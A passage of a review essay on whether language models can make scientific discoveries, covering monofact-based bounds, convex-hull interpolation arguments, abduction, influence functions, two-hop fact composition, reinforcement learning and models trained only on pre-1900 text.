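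When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once, its calibration worsened, most of all at high monofact rates, and discoveries no longer rose with the monofact rate. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration reduces the guaranteed number of discoveries. But a simpler explanation is that after five passes, the model has been trained on every monofact five times, so these may no longer function as rare facts.

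The benefit transferred only partly between sciences. Models trained on 4,000 materials examples and 4,000 DNA examples generally made more materials discoveries as the DNA monofact rate rose, though unevenly. At the highest rate, they slightly outperformed models trained on materials alone, but they were also trained on twice as many examples. Models trained only on DNA were much worse at finding materials, and their monofact rate made no difference. Rare facts from another field therefore do not seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries.

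Better information about the problem had a much larger effect than monofacts. With only the list of elements, gpt-oss-20b identified 13.9% of new materials within 16 attempts. Adding a quarter of a worked explanation by Claude Opus 5 was no better than the ordinary prompt, but half of it raised the rate to 56.4% and all of it to 97.3%. Claude had seen the answers, so its explanations may have given away much of the solution. More reasoning time also improved results, but models trained on more monofacts still did better at every level of reasoning.

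### What the bounds leave out

The theory counts statements but does not model the methods that produce them. Two models with the same training data have the same monofact rate, even if only one has learned, through reinforcement learning, to work out the consequences of the facts it was trained on. That model would have lower leakage and a higher γ, but the theory does not explain how a model achieves either.

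Mathematics shows the problem most clearly. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a statement "obvious" if the training data determine that it is true, and they place discoveries among the statements the data leave uncertain. But the training data include the axioms of mathematics, which determine the truth of every theorem that follows from them. On a strict reading, even the Riemann hypothesis would count as obvious. Mathematicians still lack a proof of it, and counting monofacts cannot show how hard a proof is to find.

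The bounds also apply to single samples, so we can infer little from them about search with a checker. Even at the floor of 0.008, 500 independent samples and a perfect checker would give about a 98% chance of at least one discovery. Where checking is slow, as in a laboratory, 24 falsehoods per discovery could still make the search impractical. The calculation also counts any discovery as a success, so it doesn't show that the search would find the one a researcher wants.

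A model can also escape the bounds by running experiments. Each result adds evidence that was not in the training data, so a statement that used to be arbitrary may become plausible.

### Does novelty stay inside the training data?

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon* that language models can only interpolate. They picture the training data as points in space that lie within a region called the *convex hull*. If the points were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the training points. Kimuya and colleagues claim that a model has no basis for producing anything outside the hull, where they think truly new ideas lie.

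This picture is misleading in spaces with many dimensions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the same definition of interpolation and argue that it almost never happens in such spaces. If each point is a person described only by height, a newcomer falls outside the hull only by being taller or shorter than everyone else. With a hundred measurements, a newcomer falls outside if *any* weighted combination of them is more extreme than everyone else's, and there are so many combinations that this is true of almost every newcomer.

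For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, the number needed before new points usually fall inside the hull is roughly

2^(*d*/2)/*d*

when *d* is large. For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points. Kimuya and colleagues themselves say that modern language models typically represent each token with between 512 and 8,192 numbers. Even for 512 dimensions, the formula gives more than 10⁷⁴ points, far beyond any possible training set. Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, so the figure is only a rough guide, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took features from a trained image-recognition network and checked whether test images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 of the 512 features, 90% did. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Such networks nevertheless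 recognise new images well, so being outside the hull does not prevent success.

Whether test images fall inside the hull depends on the space used. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network's 128 features may reflect only a few underlying variables. He compressed the features of small image classifiers to eight or even four numbers without reducing accuracy, and most test images fell inside the hull in the compressed space. Even there, being inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly, and closeness to training examples was a better one.

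The hull argument therefore fails in either kind of space. Almost every new input, even an easy one, lies outside the hull when the space has many dimensions, while new inputs may still fall inside it when the space has a few well-chosen dimensions. Kimuya and colleagues do not specify which space to use for scientific ideas, which makes their claim hard to test. These objections do not apply to the weaker claim that models do worse as problems become less like their training data. Bonnasse-Gahot's results support that claim for small image classifiers, but they do not show how far a language model can get by reasoning in many steps, each close to something familiar.

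According to Kimuya and colleagues, a task is also beyond a model's reach if it requires causal reasoning that the model has not learned from its data, or if it concerns theories or results that first became available after the training data ended. The second condition would rule out every new theorem, but AI systems have since proved famous ones.

Their experiment tested whether a language model could write a script that generates realistic measurements from a short circuit protected by diodes, which is a narrower task than discovery. They compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. The generated voltages, currents and resistances fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms for the real measurements. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, so their errors do not cancel out. Giving the model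 the full experimental procedure did not help, because all its voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' distinctive behaviour does not appear.

This is good evidence against using invented data in place of measurements, but weak evidence about discovery, because a physicist who had never measured the circuit would also struggle to predict its sensor's noise. The perfect fit may also have come from a programming mistake, such as calculating one quantity from the other two instead of simulating separate errors for each.

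### Can a model form a new explanation?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more serious argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). It uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain wets the street, and it is raining, so the street is wet. Induction finds a rule from many cases, such as repeated observations of rain followed by wet streets. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result, such as a wet street under a clear sky. The explanation may be familiar, such as a burst pipe, or may require a principle that nobody has thought of.

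Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot invent new principles. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks they cannot do *manipulative abduction*, in which a scientist arrives at a new idea by acting on an imagined situation and noticing what happens.

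Zahavy's example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the strength with which gravity pulls on it. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had nothing to push it towards a new theory of space and time. Such a system might have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan to explain the shift.

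Deduction could not have supplied the new theory's starting assumptions either, because deduction itself starts from assumptions. Einstein found a crucial one by imagining what he would experience in certain situations. Someone falling from a roof feels weightless, and someone in a sealed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects "fall" just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy attributes this step to a sense of what falling feels like, which a language model lacks. He suggests that AI systems might gain something similar from *world models*, simulated environments in which they can act and see the consequences.

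Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started with Einstein's physical assumptions, and could detect and remove the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. AI proofs of famous conjectures don't refute his argument, because a proof can start from established axioms and a question that someone has posed. He says his proposal is tailored to physics, but he thinks other fields need a comparable leap. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up that suggestion, describing four routes to creativity in mathematics without settling whether each one is abduction.

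The weakest part of the argument is the claim that new principles require bodily experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who in 1900 explained the light given off by hot objects by assuming that energy comes in amounts proportional to frequency, *E* = *hν*. Planck did not need to imagine a physical sensation, but he did have measurements to explain, so his case does not answer Zahavy's point about discoveries without an error to correct. Balani and Panda still think models lack something because, they argue, a system will give up a failing theory only if its mistakes have real consequences for it, and a model with fixed weights faces no such consequences.

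Zahavy's account suggests an answer to his point about errors. He says Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. He also thinks an AI could detect such a contradiction by searching the literature. A contradiction is a kind of error, even when every measurement agrees with the existing theory, and a model can use it to decide where to look. But the contradiction would not show which assumption to change, so this answers only part of his argument.

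Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body* (2026) offers a possible counterexample. It describes *identity abduction*, which means proposing that two apparently different structures are the same and specifying how their parts correspond. In Farmer's example, a model received a diagram from a theory of gravitational memory, the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics at the centre of the diagram was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass from distortions in images of distant galaxies, then verified the match. Farmer argues that a good diagram can make a hidden similarity visible even without bodily experience.

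One genuine case would refute the claim that models can never do this, but Farmer does not present this case as evidence of a general ability. Someone still had to give the model a revealing diagram. Matching two existing pieces of mathematics may also be easier than inventing a physical principle, although Einstein made a similar kind of match when he identified gravity with acceleration.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested part of what such a discovery requires by giving 14 models 259 problems whose stated constraints ruled out the usual answer. Several models could abandon that answer and find a correct one, which is some evidence that models are not limited to the most familiar response. But the models were given the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself what a new theory should satisfy.

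Zahavy's argument rests on how one physicist, Einstein, described his own thinking, and Zahavy did not test whether a model could reach the same idea. Training a model only on text from before Einstein's work would test this more directly. That text would include many descriptions of falling, and physicists already knew that all objects fall at the same rate. If the model failed to connect these facts with acceleration, that would suggest it lacked a method of combining ideas more than the ideas themselves.

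## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Few people outside an AI company know what its models' training data contain, so it is hard to tell whether a model lacks an idea or a method of combining ideas. Some researchers address this by tracing a model's answers to particular documents, and others train models on data they designed. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied how many facts occur only once in such data, and other groups have left out everything written after a chosen date. Other experiments vary which facts a model learns and whether its training data also show how to combine them.

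### Tracing answers to training documents

An *influence function* estimates how much a training document affected a particular answer. To measure this exactly, researchers would have to train the model again without the document, which they can't afford to do for millions of documents. The estimate is

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(document).

Here *g* is a gradient, a list of how much a small change to each weight would alter the model's error on a piece of text. If the gradients for the answer and the document point in similar directions, the document probably made the answer more likely. *H* corrects for how the gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers must approximate it.

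In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (weights). They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was when the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

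For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The full set of documents contained answers to individual steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers were not among the most influential. The influential ones tended to show a procedure instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model, and all 20 on the larger, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence slope questions with different numbers.

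On these problems, the models seem to have learned a method and applied it to new numbers. This is evidence against the view that models reason by looking up answers, but it also suggests how they might fail at the frontier. If a model learns methods from documents that demonstrate them, it may lack a method that no document demonstrates. The study can't test this, because the web is full of explanations of how to calculate slopes. Ruis and colleagues also ranked only a sample of the training data, and they acknowledge that the sample may have missed rare but decisive documents.

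Later work has questioned the technique more than the conclusion. Ruis and colleagues had checked the technique on a smaller scale, where removing influential examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's later training hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. But they did not verify that influential pretraining documents have the properties that matter to the answer. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical construction, then checking whether three influence methods could find those sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or construction. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), earlier work found a similar mismatch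 for facts, though it was smaller in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test reasoning, so the finding about procedures has still not been tested by changing the pretraining data and retraining a model.

Influence functions also suggest that methods can carry over between subjects. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) found that hard mathematics problems helped with code and that code examples helped with mathematics.

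Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of influence functions by adding a method to the training data and seeing what changes. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on the output of simple algorithms, which contains no facts about the world, before moving on to ordinary data. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that started with only 0.1–0.3% of such data learned language, code and informal mathematics better than models trained without it.

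*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) narrowed down what such a warm-up teaches. Its models began with exercises on a stack, a pile of items that can change only at the top. Spending 1% of pretraining on these exercises raised scores by up to 3.9 points on one set of questions that require several facts, even though the models predicted ordinary text only about as well as models without the warm-up. Scores improved on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare independent facts. Giving the same exercises after pretraining had no benefit. The models were small and the gain was modest, but the result is direct evidence that missing methods can limit a model even when it has the same facts as a better-performing one.

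### Facts that a model knows but cannot join

To answer a *two-hop* question, such as who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, a person first recalls that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. Language models can usually answer such questions if they write down the middle step, so the experiments make them answer immediately. A model that knows both facts but still can't answer lacks a way of combining them.

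Real facts make a poor test of whether a model can combine facts, because the training data may already contain the combined answer. To avoid this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. In one type of question they used, the model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a given actress was born.

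In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 trios, each made up of two people and a city. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data stated each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 trios, it also included a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, so the models had plenty of examples of combining the facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled those facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

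The model may fail because it stores the two facts in the wrong order. A signal passes through the layers once, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the signal has already passed the birthplace by the time the model identifies Hay. Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on each, but the model still failed. They suspect that the model represents Hay in one form when she is the answer to a question and needs a different form to look up facts about her.

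The same model did better than chance when the two facts shared a training document or appeared together in the prompt. It could also join an invented fact to a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it had always joined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% correctly. Models can therefore join separately learned facts, but unreliably, and Balesni and colleagues could not explain why they do so much better when one of the facts is real.

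In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data from the start. They trained models with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. For one group of people, the data included both single facts and combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For a second group, it included only single facts. The table shows accuracy with the most successful mixture of formats.

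| | Single facts | Two facts joined | Three facts joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People with combined facts in pretraining** | 99% | 76% | 1% |
| **People with single facts only** | 82% | 1% | 1% |

The models had most of the facts about the second group, so a lack of facts can't explain the 1% result. But the 76% result isn't clear evidence of a general method for combining facts either. Training on sentences that named the friend left accuracy at 2%, and only formats that omitted the friend's name helped. A sentence without the name states the combined fact directly, so the model may have memorised it as another single fact. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people and no reusable way of joining facts.

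They also argue that scale would not help, because models of up to 774 million parameters still scored 1% on people without combined facts. Results from larger models cast doubt on this claim. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose combinations that models were unlikely to have memorised and for which always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

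| | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 31% | 7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 60% | 34% |

All three models are now old, and all the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance with four facts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and 46% without them. The numbers carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Greenblatt could not fully rule out that Gemini was reasoning in hidden text, though he thought it unlikely.

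The improvement over GPT-4 is large, but its cause is unknown. Later models may have learned a general way of combining facts, or their training data may include more worked examples of this. How well a model retrieves the individual facts also matters. When Greenblatt restricted the test to facts he thought were better known, Claude Opus 4's two-fact score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell slightly.

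Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them, but a small model can still fail to combine them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt contained the birth years of three people and matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models), reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. None of these models had any training after pretraining. Llama 3 8B, which did better than chance on a similar test by Balesni and colleagues, had far more pretraining, plus later training.

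Allen-Zhu recommends introducing examples of joining facts early in pretraining, which fits the finding that abstract exercises help only at the start. If a model can reason in writing and knows which facts to look for, failing to join two facts without writing them out matters little. It could matter more in research if a model has to notice that two results belong together before it has any reason to write them both down, but none of these experiments tests that.

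### Scoring new combinations

Two-hop questions have one right answer, whereas ideas vary in novelty and usefulness. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both. They later expanded the paper as *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*.

The original task uses an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links. The model learns the links and then must produce a path between concepts. An everyday equivalent would be connecting a radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", the painter Vincent van Gogh and his painting *The Starry Night*. In this task, novelty is a matter of degree and paths can be any length. Earlier tests only checked whether a combination had occurred in training, and they required it to have the same form as the training examples.

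A path is useful if all its links exist and it satisfies a set of constraints. *Inclusion constraints* require certain labels and *exclusion constraints* forbid others. Breaking a constraint represents a common fault in research proposals. A path with a forbidden label is like a proposal that relies on unrealistic assumptions or unaffordable equipment, while a path missing a required label is like one that lacks a proper comparison or a detailed plan.

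Schapiro and colleagues trained models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. At a fixed size, a model can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. The 100-million-parameter models scored best with about eight layers, and did substantially worse with two to four or with twelve or more. At all three sizes, the best width was 200 to 300 times the number of layers. These figures are approximate, because an eight-layer model with that ratio would have more than 200 million parameters by the usual formula. The researchers' explanation is that very shallow models can't follow a long chain of links and very narrow ones can't represent enough concepts at once.

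The smaller models mostly made up concepts or links. At 100 million parameters, these errors fell sharply, and paths that were invalid as a whole became almost as common. Larger models therefore had less trouble with individual concepts and links, and relatively more with combining them.

Models of every size showed a trade-off between novelty and usefulness, with paths becoming less novel as the number of constraints rose. The task itself may cause some of this, since each constraint rules out some paths, but the researchers partly adjusted for that by comparing the paths with simple one-link paths under the same constraints. They suggested that the same trade-off explains why language models propose new research ideas that turn out to be impractical. The original paper called it a fundamental characteristic of current language models, which is a strong claim to base on models of 100 million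 parameters. The January 2026 revision is more cautious and describes the findings as a starting point for studying larger models.

The expanded paper drops control of the training data and tests 35 existing models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a benchmark called KOMBINE. It gives a model two unrelated things and asks for a connection between them. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 noticed that barnacles live on one and dust mites in the other, and proposed a drone that cleans whales as a vacuum cleaner cleans mattresses. The benchmark bases surprise and originality on semantic distance,

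distance = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*),

where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of two things. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Almost every model outscored the 75 people who took the same tests. The models scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on *blending* (merging two things into a coherent new one) than on finding associations or analogies. They had particular trouble finding an abstract idea that both things shared. Since models can link distant things and still fail to merge them, the result suggests that they are limited more by a weak method of combining ideas than by missing ideas.

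### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model methods that nobody has written down. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two camps. One argues that reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, and the other argues that it builds new ones.

Much of the dispute concerns *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

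1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Take an invented test with one easy problem and one hard one:

| | Easy, per attempt | Hard, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training has made this model much better with one attempt but much worse with 256. It now mostly uses approaches that usually work and almost never uses the one that solves the hard problem.

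Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared *base models*, which have not yet undergone reinforcement learning, with trained versions of the same models, across several model families and training algorithms. They concluded that the trained models used only lines of reasoning that the base models could already produce, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. If they are right, reinforcement learning makes known methods more reliable but does not supply missing ones.

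However, pass@k is a doubtful measure of reasoning because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. The answers in AIME, an American school competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. A base model that gives more varied answers will therefore gain more from luck.

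An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 did not show the gain. Training only on problems that the model had failed in eight out of eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that the model forgot easy problems as it learned hard ones. It attributes this to a tendency to keep relying on the features the base model already has.

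*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving models guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the edge of their ability. Reinforcement learning then made the new patterns reliable. The experiment shows that training can teach a model a method it lacked. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can invent a method by itself, because the teacher supplied the method.

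The best evidence for new strategies comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), because the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. They pretrained a model on chains of elementary symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. A simpler method, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, helped at first but then stopped working.

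A similar result held for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely produced certain valid short solutions in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could find them within 16. It had learned to do several elementary steps at once, and could use these shortcuts with new variables and in one type of problem that its training had not required. But in the symbol task, reinforcement learning produced new strategies only if pretraining had already organised the elementary steps into procedures.

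Both camps can point to good evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* makes essentially this argument for counting the result as a new ability. What one calls it hardly matters for research, but the initial success rate does, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. At one in a million, it would rarely get any unless it could start from easier problems.

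Two studies suggest that training may need to change very little in a model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write solutions, but replaced its preferred next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In one competition problem, the base model overlooked the overlap between two families of solutions, but with the trained model's tokens it checked for one. The base model evidently had most of what it needed except for a few decisions about what to do next, which are part of a method of combining ideas. In a narrower test, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

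### Learning to combine known skills

The part of this dispute most relevant to missing methods is whether a model that can do two operations separately can learn from reward alone to do one after the other. For example, suppose *g* doubles the first letter of a word and *f* reverses the word. Then *g*(cat) is "ccat" and *f*(*g*(cat)) is "tacc". According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can learn to combine operations this way.

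*Select and Improve* itself found a case where reinforcement learning failed to teach models to combine skills they already had. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system in which values wrap around as hours do on a clock. Each part requires the model either to calculate a result or to work backwards from one. All the models first learned the separate skills from worked examples, and some also saw examples with two parts chained together. Reinforcement learning then used chains of three to five parts. The models that had studied two-part chains improved substantially on these longer chains, while those that had studied only the separate skills didn't improve at all.

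In that setting, the models clearly lacked a method, and training with reward alone did not fix this. The result may differ from Yuan and colleagues' because of what the models had learned earlier. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, using synthetic problems, that models need at least a little exposure to a rare setting in pretraining before they can generalise to it. Adding an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computation.

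Once a model has a basic ability to combine skills, practice seems to extend it. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second, and tested them on chains of three. The table compares their results with those of models trained on single problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Practice on single problems | Practice on pairs |
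|---|---|---|
| **4 billion** | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| **8 billion** | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| **14 billion** | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| **30 billion** | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on tasks that combine skills can also improve the separate skills, but *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on the separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. Training on published papers may have the same drawback, because papers mostly leave out how researchers chose and combined their ideas.

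*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) looked for combinations with a new structure, a bigger novelty than a longer chain of the same kind. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from a given set of numbers. The solution (8 − 2) × (5 + 1) has two independent halves, while 8 − (2 × (5 + 1)) must be worked out from the inside. Reinforcement learning helped models solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures absent from training, which suggests that they were reusing parts of earlier solutions. The models learned balanced structures first and continued to struggle when the complicated part came on the right, as in the second example.

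*OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, goes further by separating three kinds of generalisation:

- *Exploratory* problems need a known method on a harder case. A model that has learned to count the rectangles in an eight-sided figure might have to do so for a twelve-sided one.
- *Compositional* problems need two methods that the model has learned separately, such as finding the roots of an equation and then their greatest common divisor.
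- *Transformative* problems look familiar but need a different approach. Someone used to adding numbers one at a time might have to sum the first million whole numbers by pairing the largest with the smallest.

Reinforcement learning on Qwen models produced clear gains on exploratory problems, much smaller ones on compositional problems and almost none on transformative problems. This is the pattern one would expect if the models lacked methods, since the facts involved are elementary and the models fail at joining procedures or abandoning a familiar one. The training may have made them less able to abandon a familiar procedure, because rewarding a model for the usual approach could strengthen its habit of using it. The small compositional gains also fit the finding that practice on separate skills isn't enough, so practice on combinations might have increased them.

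### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones now solving open problems, because controlling what a model is trained on is expensive. Allen-Zhu estimates that pretraining one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens cost about $100,000, and a study that withholds different facts or methods needs many such runs.

Some small-scale findings do hold for larger models. Allen-Zhu used synthetic tasks and models below 100 million parameters to predict which network designs would learn better, and those predictions mostly held at 8 billion parameters. But claims about what a model of a given size can't do have not held up well, as the results on joining two facts show. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn to join two facts and then struggle with longer chains, much as Greenblatt's models did with four facts.

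Scale may also help more with some kinds of invention than with others. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.61 between models' scores on KOMBINE and their general ability, as measured by a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. *CreativeBench* (2026) found that larger models were better at combining existing ideas but gained much less at exploring new kinds of solution. The paper attributes this to more training strengthening a model's preference for the usual solution as well as its knowledge. If so, adding text to pretraining would help more when a model lacks ideas to combine than when it lacks methods of combining them. But the benchmark used existing models, which also differ in their data and later training, so its results cannot isolate the effect of size.

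## Models trained only on historical text

A model trained only on text from before a discovery cannot recall that discovery, so if it reaches the same result, it must have built the result from older ideas. Several groups have trained such models, some of them larger than the models in most of the controlled experiments above, but nobody has reported a clear rediscovery of a major theory.

### The Einstein test

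In a February 2026 interview at the Indian Institute of Science, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a test that would convince him an AI system had general intelligence (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He would train a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems clearly couldn't do this and that one that could was still a few years away.

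A formal version, known as the Einstein test, would go as follows:

1. The developer submits the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee chooses a historical discovery and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the time, without pointing to facts that only hindsight makes important.
4. If the system asks for an experiment, the testers supply the result, provided that scientists of the period could have carried it out.

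The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The third step is hard to do fairly. One suggested challenge for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But Einstein's 1905 theory predicted time dilation before anyone had measured it, so the question gives away part of the answer. Even a neutral question about gravity would help the system by revealing which subject needs a new theory.

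The cutoff date determines which ideas the model can draw on. By 1911 Einstein had proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent (1907), Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one four-dimensional geometry (1908), and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the calculus of curved spaces that Einstein later needed for general relativity (1900). A model with a 1911 cutoff could have most of the main ideas, so it would be tested mainly on combining them. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to find the first two itself. All three works appeared in German or French, so a model trained on English text might lack them even with the later cutoff.

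### A physicist from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come closest to running the test. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and at special and general relativity.

Hla described puzzling observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*. The model mostly failed, producing plausible language about physics without seeming to grasp how the phenomena were related. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea that light comes in quanta.

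That answer may have been less original than it sounds. By 1897 the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays as many independent pulses in the aether, and Newton had thought of light as particles two centuries earlier. The model could have borrowed either idea. A reader who knows that quantum theory came next is also likely to notice the one answer that resembles it and overlook the others.

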